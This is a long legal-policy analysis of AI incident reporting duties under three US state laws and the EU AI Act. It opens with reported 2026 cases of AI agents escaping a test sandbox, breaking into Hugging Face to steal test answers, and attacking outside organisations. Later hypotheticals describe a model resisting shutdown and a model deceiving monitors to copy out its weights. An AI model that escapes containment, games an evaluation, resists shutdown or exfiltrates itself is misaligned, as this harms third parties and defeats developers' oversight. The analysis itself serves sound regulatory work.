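On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent came from its own laboratory. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe an internal evaluation of hacking ability that involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off some of its product safeguards and placed the models in an environment without internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. The public broadcaster KQED reported that when OpenAI made its announcement, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data.

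Anthropic disclosed similar events the same summer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

OpenAI also notified the European AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. It did not formally report two other events, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, which independent researchers discovered, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and reportedly tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told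 Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems event and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the EU duty narrowly. That is plausible, but it isn't obvious that any of the three events caused one of the harms listed in the Act. Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the breach that it did report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. OpenAI has signed the Code, and the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case better than any of the harms in the Act. If OpenAI relied on that category, it had to decide which breaches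 were "serious", which the Code leaves largely to the company's judgement.

### Whether the events met California's definition

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force that summer. Arnold and Llerena found no physical injury and only limited financial harm in the Hugging Face case, which rules out the three parts of the law's definition that require harm. The same would hold for Anthropic's incidents if they injured nobody. The remaining part is deception of the developer, which Arnold and Llerena break into three elements.

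They think the models may have used deceptive techniques, since the models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide what they did. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a controlled setting, not deception or an attack on a real company.

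Arnold and Llerena regard the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, as the hardest to satisfy, because the actual harm was so far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. One could reasonably reply that the test is what the model's conduct demonstrates about risk, and that the harm it did is only part of the evidence. Autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control are both on California's list of ways a catastrophe can happen, and these models did both. But this argument helps only if the models also deceived OpenAI, which remains uncertain. On these facts, it seems unclear whether the incident is reportable under California's law, but it probably is not.

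State officials were less hesitant. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local. His statement is good evidence of how the agency will treat similar events, though a court could presumably read the statute differently.

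Even if an incident is not reportable, a company can still face an investigation or lawsuit over it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, as reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta then sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

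The case has also produced some agreement that the definition is too narrow. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier and broader bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) concluded that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

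Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the deception limb is circular. A developer or an official often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether risk has risen, without the kind of information that a report is supposed to produce. They would make weight theft and loss of control reportable even without harm. They would also add events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. "Unexpected" is hardly more precise than "materially increased", so reporting would still require judgement. Mistakes would be less serious, though, because a developer that reports too much under the present state laws has only had to write a short statement. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to refine the categories by rule as they learn which reports are useful.

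### The European response and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

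Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Stanciuc places the requests to the two companies in October and adds that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, the investigations could start in December at the earliest, and the decision could slip to January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If so, the investigations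 would concern how the companies managed risk, and the companies could not answer them by showing that they had filed an incident report.

Both companies may reply that the Act doesn't apply. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Lawyers have argued that these provisions place the two incidents outside the Commission's authority because both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

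This argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company can use. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU in July, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model's release. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. The recital on serious incidents also mentions development. If everything before release were exempt, these passages would have little effect, though they could still apply to further development of a model already on sale.

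The exclusion's exception for testing in real-world conditions probably doesn't help the Commission, even though the agents acted on real systems. The Act defines such testing as a planned exercise for gathering data outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to leave the test environment.

If the exemption covers every test of an unreleased model, the EU duty will not apply in the period when an escape could be most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than the public ones most of the time, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards.

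### Where classification goes wrong

A serious event may not have to be reported under any of these laws. Suppose an unreleased model takes over part of its developer's computing cluster and resists attempts to shut it down for two days, until engineers cut the power. The model hides nothing, injures nobody and damages no equipment. The state laws don't cover this event, because their loss-of-control provision requires an injury and their deception provision doesn't apply to a model that hides nothing. In the EU, the event causes none of the harms listed in the Act. A developer that signed the Code might have to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach, but could argue that the report was voluntary if the research exemption applies.

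Harm that builds up gradually is also easy to miss. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft for focusing on single systems and single failures, when some of the most serious risks come from AI systems interacting. The state laws have the same limitation, since their definition of catastrophic risk counts only the casualties or damage from a single incident. If agents from several companies caused a hundred separate losses of $20 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but each loss would be far below the threshold.

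Much smaller events can require reports almost everywhere. If a frontier model operating a robot arm in a customer's warehouse ignored a command to stop and broke a worker's finger, that would probably be a loss of control causing bodily injury, which the developer would have to report in all three states from January 2027. A temporarily impaired hand is serious harm to health under the Commission's draft, so the AI Office would probably expect a report as well. Five offices would then receive reports of the injury, even though possibly none would be told about the two days in which a developer could not shut down its own model.

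A company can also describe one event under two names. If a model deceives its developer's monitors in order to copy its own weights to an outside server, the company might report "deceptive techniques" to California and a "serious cybersecurity breach" to the AI Office. Both labels could be correct, but an official who saw only one filing would learn only part of what happened, and a researcher who later compared the published summaries might count two events. OpenAI has publicly used a third term, "misalignment", for some of its other cases, meaning that a model took actions its developer did not expect.

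The company can remedy this mostly through paperwork, by giving each filing the same internal reference number and factual account, putting the legal label in a separate field, and listing the other authorities that have received a report. It also needs to check that its explanations are consistent across filings. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that told one government that risk had materially increased and another that nothing had changed would have difficulty relying on that exception.

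## Filing with several authorities on different deadlines

A developer may have anywhere from 24 hours to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the authority. The periods also start at different moments, so the authority with the shortest deadline does not always receive the first report.

### What starts each clock

| Rule | The clock starts when the developer | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
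| California | discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
| Illinois | learns enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| All three states, in an emergency | discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
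| EU Code of Practice | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other listed harms |

The Illinois General Assembly based its reporting deadline on what a developer knows, so developers can't gain time by postponing the meeting at which they would classify the event.

New York's act has the same trigger and adds a second, a "determination" that an incident has occurred, according to a restatement by IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management reference works. The act joins the two with "or" and doesn't specify which one governs. A determination will usually come after a reasonable belief, so if the earlier trigger always governed, the determination would rarely matter. A lawyer could therefore argue that a developer may wait for its determination. This argument would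 rarely help a company that also files in Illinois, because it has to write the report by the earlier date anyway.

California's statute does not define "discovering". Legislators in New York and Illinois later chose more specific wording, so a developer could argue that "discovering" an incident in California means confirming it. But California's statute doesn't require certainty, and a developer that had believed for weeks that an incident had occurred would struggle to show it had not discovered one.

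The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. METR's summary lists the 24-hour window in a table of reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the notice always goes there. In California and New York, the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the emergency rule, so the emergency notice arguably replaces the ordinary report. The Illinois act has no such wording. Filing both is safer in all three states.

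The emergency duty can come too late because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and every kind of incident except deception requires that somebody has already been harmed. If a developer learns on Monday that thieves have its model weights and plan to use them to injure people on Friday, these acts don't require it to warn anyone before Friday. Even the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would not expire until Saturday.

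The Code's deadlines allow for "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. The Code also counts the days from when a signatory becomes "aware" of its model's involvement, but requires a report even if the signatory only reasonably suspects that involvement. A signatory should probably count from the suspicion, because otherwise the deadline for a suspected link would start only once the signatory had confirmed it, and the reference to suspicion would have little effect.

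From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have similar limits under Article 73: 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Within these limits, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days can also start when the deployer (the business using the system) becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that is slow to tell the provider could leave it little or no time to report.

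All of these deadlines depend on what a company knew and when, which outsiders can rarely check. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September 2026 that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis thinks that report concerns the German-language website that OpenAI's agents had used as a forum, although Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not formally reported that event. Hennis also points out that the Commission did not disclose when the report arrived or which provision it came under. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether it was late. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

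### A worked timeline

Suppose that in 2027 thieves use model weights stolen from an AI developer in an attack that injures one person at hour 0. The developer, which has signed the Code, suspects at hour 10 that the attackers used its model, reasonably believes it at hour 30, and confirms it on day 6 (taken as hour 144). It learns of the theft and the injury together, and at hour 30 it also finds signs that the thieves are about to attack again.

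The dates below rest on some further assumptions:

- "discovery" happens when the developer has a reasonable belief, at hour 30;
- the suspicion at hour 10 is strong enough to start the Code's clock;
- the theft counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code;
- the developer resolves the incident on day 40;
- a day is exactly 24 hours (official rules for counting days often leave out the first day, which can add some hours).

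| Filing | Clock starts | Time allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice to police or another suitable authority | Hour 30 | 24 hours | Hour 54 (2 days 6 hours) |
| Illinois emergency agency and attorney general | Hour 30 | 72 hours | Hour 102 (4 days 6 hours) |
| New York's DIGIT office | Hour 30 | 72 hours | Hour 102 (4 days 6 hours) |
| EU AI Office, initial report | Hour 10 | 5 days | Hour 130 (5 days 10 hours) |
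| California's Office of Emergency Services | Hour 30 | 15 days | Hour 390 (16 days 6 hours) |
| EU AI Office, intermediate report | Hour 130, if the developer files the initial report then | 4 weeks | Hour 802 (33 days 10 hours) |
| EU AI Office, final report | Day 40 | 60 days | Day 100 |

Apart from the emergency notice, the developer must file initial reports with five offices. All but California's are due before the developer has confirmed what happened.

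The California deadline also varies most with the assumptions. The report would be due at hour 370 if discovery meant suspicion, and at hour 504 (day 21) if it meant confirmation. In New York, a developer that counted only from its determination would have until hour 216 (day 9). If the suspicion at hour 10 was only a hunch, the AI Office's deadline would move to hour 150.

Other facts would change the order. If the attack had also permanently disabled a power station, the report to the AI Office would be due at hour 58 under the two-day rule, well before the reports to Illinois and New York. If the developer had discovered the theft a month before the attack, its five-day deadline under the Code would have passed before anyone was hurt and before the state reporting periods began.

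A single emergency notice might satisfy all three states' acts if it went to a federal agency with jurisdiction in each state, such as the FBI. The acts require notice to "an authority" but don't require that authority to be in the state concerned.

### What each report must contain

The state reports are short enough that a developer could probably fit one on a single page. The reporting forms in all three states must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. In Illinois, a report can comply with the act without describing the developer's response to the theft.

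A signatory's initial report to the AI Office must cover the incident's start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the signatory's response, and any actions the signatory recommends to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The signatory provides this information to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know. Hennis reports that the Commission's spokesperson described incident reports as "not just a tick-box" and stressed that a provider must be precise about the measures it intends to take.

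Neither kind of report contains everything in the other. The Code doesn't require a company to explain why an event meets the legal definition, which is the hardest part of a state report, and the states don't require it to identify causes, which take the longest to establish. The company investigates those causes itself. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation.

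The rules on updating a report also differ. In the three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, but the acts themselves require no follow-up. Under the Code, a signatory must update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident is resolved when the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A signatory can cover several similar incidents in its reports on the first if it meets the deadlines for that one. It must keep its records for at least five years.

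### The published forms

Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports to California confidentially through an online portal, which is linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page does not list the form's questions, so the statute's four items are the best public guide to them. There are also no published examples, as the state web page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no filed summary of incidents so far.

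The European Commission published its template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm act legal suggests that the template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. That seems to be a defect, because a signatory may send the AI Office several versions of the same report over a period of months.

The Commission's separate draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have such a field. It also has fields for the incident date, the detection date and the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability". ("Manufacturer" is not the Act's usual term, so the Commission probably adapted the form from one for physical products.) Separating these dates would be useful on any incident form, because disputes about when the reporting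 period began are mostly about which date counts.

### Confidentiality and onward sharing

The states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, but officials can still share them. In California and Illinois, officials may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies, and must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. "State agencies" probably means each state's own, so neither act clearly allows officials to send a report to another state.

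New York's office has more freedom. It may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, a phrase broad enough to include authorities in Illinois or the EU. This fits Narayan's proposal for a channel between the states. The office may consider trade secrets and security but does not have to. The act keeps forwarded reports exempt under New York's public-records law, but it cannot control whether the recipient's own law makes them public.

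Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. They may share it with foreign regulators where necessary, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. A developer should therefore expect some American officials to see what it told others, while sharing between the EU and the US is possible but less likely.

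### Three ways to organise the work

A developer could run a separate process for each law, perhaps with a team in Brussels for the Code and a law firm for each state. Each authority would receive only what its law requires, and the California team could wait for confirmed facts. The main drawback is that up to four teams would separately question the same engineers who were trying to contain the theft.

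Separate teams can also miss deadlines. The acts treat the company as one developer, so the time to file probably starts running when any team has the key facts. If the Brussels team in the example had those facts at hour 30 and told the Illinois lawyers at hour 90, the lawyers would have 12 hours left to file.

Reports filed at different times can also contradict each other. Suppose a developer tells Illinois that a theft was caused by a stolen password, then tells California twelve days later that a contractor was responsible. The developer was honest both times, but Illinois does not require it to amend its report, so the earlier account may stay on file. If both states then forwarded their reports to the federal government, it would have conflicting explanations of the same theft.

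A second option is to apply the strictest rule everywhere. No single law is the strictest on every point, so the company would have to combine the Code's early trigger, the states' 72-hour deadline (or two days for infrastructure), and the Code's longer list of required contents. In the example, all five offices would receive a report by hour 82, which is 20 hours before the Illinois and New York deadlines and almost 13 days before California's.

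This is simple enough for a tired employee to follow at night, and late reports should be rare. But at hour 82 the developer is still 62 hours from confirming the facts. If it then found that the attackers had used a different model, five offices would hold a report of an incident that never met the definition. The state acts let developers amend reports but have no procedure for withdrawing them. The extra harm is limited, though, because four of the five offices would have received the mistaken report on the ordinary deadlines anyway.

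The strictest-rule approach works much less well for definitions than for deadlines. A state report must explain why the event qualifies, and a developer can't truthfully do that for an event that it thinks falls only under EU law. Sending the report anyway might also weaken its confidentiality, because the states' exemptions cover reports "of a critical safety incident". Officials would presumably still try to protect a report made in good faith. The agencies would also have more reports to sort through. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

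The remaining option is one factual record with a short legal annex for each authority. A single team keeps a dated account of what happened, noting when the company learned each fact, from whom, and whether the company has confirmed it. Lawyers then write the annexes, each explaining why the event meets that authority's definition and adding anything that only that authority wants. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) argues more broadly that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record.

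The company has to pay for most of this before anything goes wrong. It needs people who can keep the record current at any hour and someone authorized to release it. According to act legal, the Commission wants providers to track information continuously because evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. A mistake in a shared record reaches every authority at once, and a slow approval can delay every report. Investigators or opponents in a lawsuit may demand the record, which is a good reason to keep legal advice out of it.

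For a developer that files under all four laws, the shared record still seems clearly best, as long as the developer files a first version in time for the 72-hour deadlines, even if it is incomplete. A shared record is also the easiest option to adapt for new recipients. Hoefer reports that a White House task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately, and that an official is designing a disclosure process. A developer with a shared record would add one more annex for that process. A smaller company whose models fall only under the EU's threshold has one set of deadlines to meet and doesn't need a shared record.

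Early reports will sometimes be wrong, however a company organises the work. The company can limit the damage by stating in each report when its information was current ("as known at hour 100"), separating confirmed facts from suspicions, and sending any correction to every authority that has received a report. In the example, the developer would send the same correction to Illinois, New York and the AI Office on day 6, without waiting for the four-week update. California's first report would contain the corrected account.

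## When a state accepts a federal report instead of its own

A shared record makes each filing easier but doesn't reduce the number of filings. A developer can skip a filing only if the law that requires it accepts a report made elsewhere. By default the state acts do not, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1424* (2026) and section 30 of the Illinois act provide that their duties apply in addition to those in other laws.

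Each of the three state acts has one exception, an *equivalence clause*, which treats compliance with another government's rule as compliance with the state's own. The clauses cover only federal rules, so a report that a developer files in New York within 72 hours cannot replace the one it must file in California within 15 days, even though both states define the incident in the same words.

### From designation to deemed compliance

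California's clause came first, and legislators in New York and Illinois adapted it. The clause has four stages, set out in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

The process starts with a *designation*, an agency's formal finding that an outside rule qualifies. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document by adopting a regulation. The federal rule's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, although it need not require companies to report to California. The rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A general data-breach law would probably fail that condition, even if it required AI companies to report stolen model weights.

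A developer that wants to use the designated rule then declares its intent to the Office. The relief applies only after this declaration, so a developer that files a federal report on Monday and declares on Friday can't safely assume that Monday's report counts.

Once a developer has made the declaration, it has *deemed compliance*, which means California treats it as complying with the reporting section "to the extent" that it meets the federal rule. Any failure to meet the federal rule becomes a violation of California law. This matters most for federal guidance documents, which are normally voluntary, but the declaration makes them binding under California law.

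Deemed compliance ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes its regulation. The Office must revoke the regulation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, but the developer keeps its status until the revocation. If a federal agency weakened its rule in March and the Office revoked its regulation in September, developers could follow the weaker rule for six months without breaking state law.

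Declaring also carries some risk for the developer. Suppose all three states have designated a federal rule with a 24-hour deadline, and a developer that has declared in each state files its federal report after 40 hours. The developer has violated all three acts, although without the declarations it would have met the states' own deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days.

It is less clear whether Illinois could fine a developer for filing its federal report late. The Illinois act penalizes large developers that fail to report an incident "as required by Section 15", but the equivalence clause is in section 17. A lawyer could argue that a late federal report violates the act without incurring that penalty. The argument is weaker in New York, where the penalty covers failures to report under section 1422, which contains both the reporting duty and the equivalence clause.

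A developer might avoid the problem by withdrawing its declaration at hour 20, before the federal deadline, and returning to the state's own deadline. None of the clauses sets a notice period for withdrawal. Illinois could add one fairly easily, because developers there must withdraw the way the agency describes on its website.

### Where the three clauses differ

| | California, section 22757.13(h)–(j) | New York, section 1422(8)–(10) | Illinois, section 17 |
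|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Designation | Office of Emergency Services "may" designate by regulation | DIGIT "may" designate by regulation | Emergency agency "shall" designate on its website, after consulting the attorney general |
| Incident reporting in the federal rule | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
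| Catastrophic risk | Rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate it | Same as California | Rule must be intended to do so in ways substantially equivalent to the act |
| Independent audits | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements |
| What the developer is deemed to comply with | The incident-reporting section | The duty to report incidents | The whole act |
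| Copies of federal reports | Not required | Required, at the same time as the federal filing | Not required |
| If the federal rule stops qualifying | Office must revoke its regulation | DIGIT must revoke its regulation | Agency must update the guidance on its website |

The copy requirement in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) means that DIGIT still receives the federal report, even though a New York developer avoids writing a second one. New York's data-breach law already worked similarly. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 899-AA*, a company that has notified the affected people under certain other laws need not notify them again, but it must still notify the attorney general, the department of state and the state police.

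New York's clause also gives the narrowest relief, because it covers only the duty to report critical safety incidents. Large developers must still send DIGIT their regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and would have to follow any extra reporting rules that DIGIT adopts under its general rulemaking power, which appears in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). California's duty to send internal-use summaries also remains in force after a declaration, because it is in a different section from the equivalence clause.

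The Illinois clause offers more relief but is much harder to satisfy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls it broader than the other two because a federal rule must also match the state's risk-assessment and audit obligations. In return, the developer is deemed to comply with "this Act". Read literally, that would include the act's whistleblower protections, annual disclosure statements and the fees that fund the agency, even if the federal rule covered none of them.

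Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the relief more narrowly, as covering only the "corresponding requirements" of the act. That makes sense, since it would be odd for a federal rule on reporting and audits to cancel an employee's protection against retaliation. But legislators in California and New York expressly limited the relief to incident reporting, and the Illinois legislators who adapted their text did not. Until the agency or a court settles the point, a developer in Illinois would be wise to keep meeting every duty that the federal rule doesn't cover.

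The audit condition has a drafting problem. The federal rule must require independent audits of both a large developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting, but Illinois's own audit doesn't cover incident reporting. Read literally, the condition would exclude a federal law that copied the Illinois act word for word. The agency could probably avoid this result, because the condition compares the federal audits with those "required by this Act", which suggests that Illinois did not mean to demand more of the federal government than of itself. The clause also requires a federal audit from January 2027, a year before Illinois requires its own.

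Illinois may also have trouble ending a developer's deemed compliance. In the other two states, that status ends if the agency revokes the designation, but the Illinois clause mentions only the developer's own withdrawal. A developer could argue that its status continues after the agency removes the federal rule from its website. The better reading is probably that the clause protects only developers who follow a designated rule, and that a rule the agency has removed is no longer designated.

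### What "substantially equivalent" has to mean

None of the three acts defines "substantially equivalent". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) paraphrases it as "substantially similar to, or more rigorous than", which is probably a little looser, since two rules can be similar without having the same effect.

The difficult case is a federal rule that is stricter than state law in one way and more lenient in another. Suppose a federal agency requires a report within 24 hours of a reasonable belief that a loss of control or a theft of weights has killed someone, or that a catastrophe, as the states define it, has occurred. The rule doesn't cover nonfatal injuries, unless they are part of a catastrophe, or deception of the developer. Illinois couldn't designate this rule because the rule requires no audits, but California and New York would have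 to decide whether it qualifies.

| Event | Federal rule | California and New York without a designation | If both states designate the rule and the developer declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes control and kills one person | Report within 24 hours | Report within 15 days (California) and 72 hours (New York) | Federal report within 24 hours, with a copy to New York |
| A model escapes control and breaks one person's arm | No report | Same deadlines | Probably no report to anyone |
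| A model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | No report | Same deadlines | Probably no report to anyone |

New York would learn of the death two days sooner than under its own deadline, but neither state would necessarily learn of the other two events.

The words "to the extent" give weak support to the argument that a developer is deemed compliant only for events the federal rule covers, and must still report the broken arm and the deception to the states. That result is attractive, but under the clauses, compliance depends on how far the *developer* meets the federal rule, however little of the state's definition that rule covers. A developer that does everything the federal rule requires has met it completely, even if the rule didn't require a report.

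The agency therefore needs to settle the question before it designates a rule, which is a strong reason to insist that both the definition and the deadline match. The text supports that approach, because the clauses compare requirements for "critical safety incident reporting", and each act defines a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event. A federal rule that leaves out one of the four imposes no requirement for that kind of event.

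According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the reporting system is meant to help the state keep track of severe or risky events and deal with them promptly. A short deadline doesn't serve that purpose for events that nobody has to report. Leaving out deception would be especially serious, because deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that a developer must report even if no one has been hurt yet.

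A developer could reply that "substantially" must allow some differences, and that an agency may weigh a rule as a whole. That seems right for small differences. If a federal rule used the states' four categories but counted an injury only if it needed medical treatment, an agency could reasonably accept it, particularly if the deadline was shorter. An agency would find it much harder to justify accepting a rule that dropped a whole category.

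Because the states' deadlines differ, some could also accept a federal rule that others could not. If a federal rule used the states' exact definition and set a 10-day deadline, California could designate it because its own deadline is 15 days. New York and Illinois probably could not, because they allow only 72 hours. The rule would also need something like the states' 24-hour notice for emergencies, because that notice is part of the reporting duty that the clauses replace.

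California and New York might be able to accept an imperfect federal rule in part, by writing a regulation that designates it only for the events it covers. The developer in the example would then use the federal report for the death and file state reports for the broken arm and the deception. A developer could challenge a partial designation because the clauses don't mention one, but an agency that may decline to designate a rule at all can plausibly designate it on narrower terms. New York has the stronger argument because DIGIT also has general power to make rules implementing the act.

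### Illinois's duty to designate, and what the states have done so far

Under the Illinois clause, the agency "shall" designate "one or more" federal rules that meet the conditions, but there may be none to designate. The law firm Davis Polk (2026), writing about New York's act after Governor Hochul signed the final version in March, found that no existing federal standard for incident reporting could qualify. The next section covers whether later federal measures change that.

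Illinois's duty to designate a rule is more naturally read as arising only when a qualifying rule exists than as requiring the state to designate something anyway, perhaps by relaxing its conditions. The agency has power to designate only rules that meet all the conditions. If none did and a developer asked a court to order a designation, the court would have nothing lawful to order. The agency must also publish a process for declaring intent, which it can do now.

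The word will matter more if a federal rule does qualify. Officials in California or New York could then decline to designate it because they wanted to keep receiving reports directly, but Illinois officials could not refuse for that reason. They could still find that the rule wasn't substantially equivalent, and the term is so vague that a reluctant agency would have considerable discretion.

No state appears to have designated a federal rule by early December 2026. California's clause has been in force since January, but in August the Cal OES reporting page mentioned neither a federal alternative nor a way to declare an intent to use one. The clauses in New York and Illinois are not yet in force. EconoTimes mentioned no designation in its November article on DIGIT.

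New York is unlikely to move quickly even if a candidate appears. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to Davis Polk, the department's regulations must also go through notice and comment, which lets the public respond to a draft. Illinois can designate a rule on its website, which should be faster but gives outsiders less opportunity to object.

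State legislators can avoid this delay by naming the accepted federal rules in the statute. New York's data security law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 899-BB*) does this for companies that comply with federal rules on financial privacy and health information. But it accepts those rules "as amended from time to time", so New York would keep accepting them even if the federal government weakened them, unless legislators changed the law. Legislators also could not have named a federal rule in the AI acts if no suitable rule existed.

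### Whether the clauses are a good idea

The most obvious benefit is less duplication. If a federal reporting rule took effect with no equivalence clauses, a developer required to report everywhere would send six reports on one incident, one to a federal agency and the usual five to the states and the EU. If all three states designated the federal rule, the developer would send the federal report, a copy of it to New York, and the EU report. It would also have one fewer definition to apply and one fewer set of explanations to keep consistent.

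The clauses save less work than those numbers suggest. The state reports are short, and the three states define the incident identically, so a developer that has written one report has done most of the work for the others. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as already "essentially a national framework". The clauses would save more if other states passed similar laws with different deadlines or definitions, since a single federal report could then replace many state ones. Davis Polk similarly describes New York's clause as an apparent attempt to "future-proof" the act.

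Supporters can also argue that the clauses encourage federal action, because a federal agency could write a rule knowing that the states might accept it without a dispute over whether federal law overrides theirs. Governors have presented their laws partly as substitutes for a federal one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom on the need for state policy "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", and the Daily Herald reported that Pritzker, when he signed the Illinois act, called on Congress and the president to pass similar legislation.

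This incentive is probably weak. A federal rule qualifies only if it is about as strict as state law, so a company that wants lighter duties gains little from it. It would do better to lobby for a federal law that displaces the state acts, which would also remove the acts' other requirements. The clauses are more useful to a company that accepts the states' standard and mainly wants to file fewer reports.

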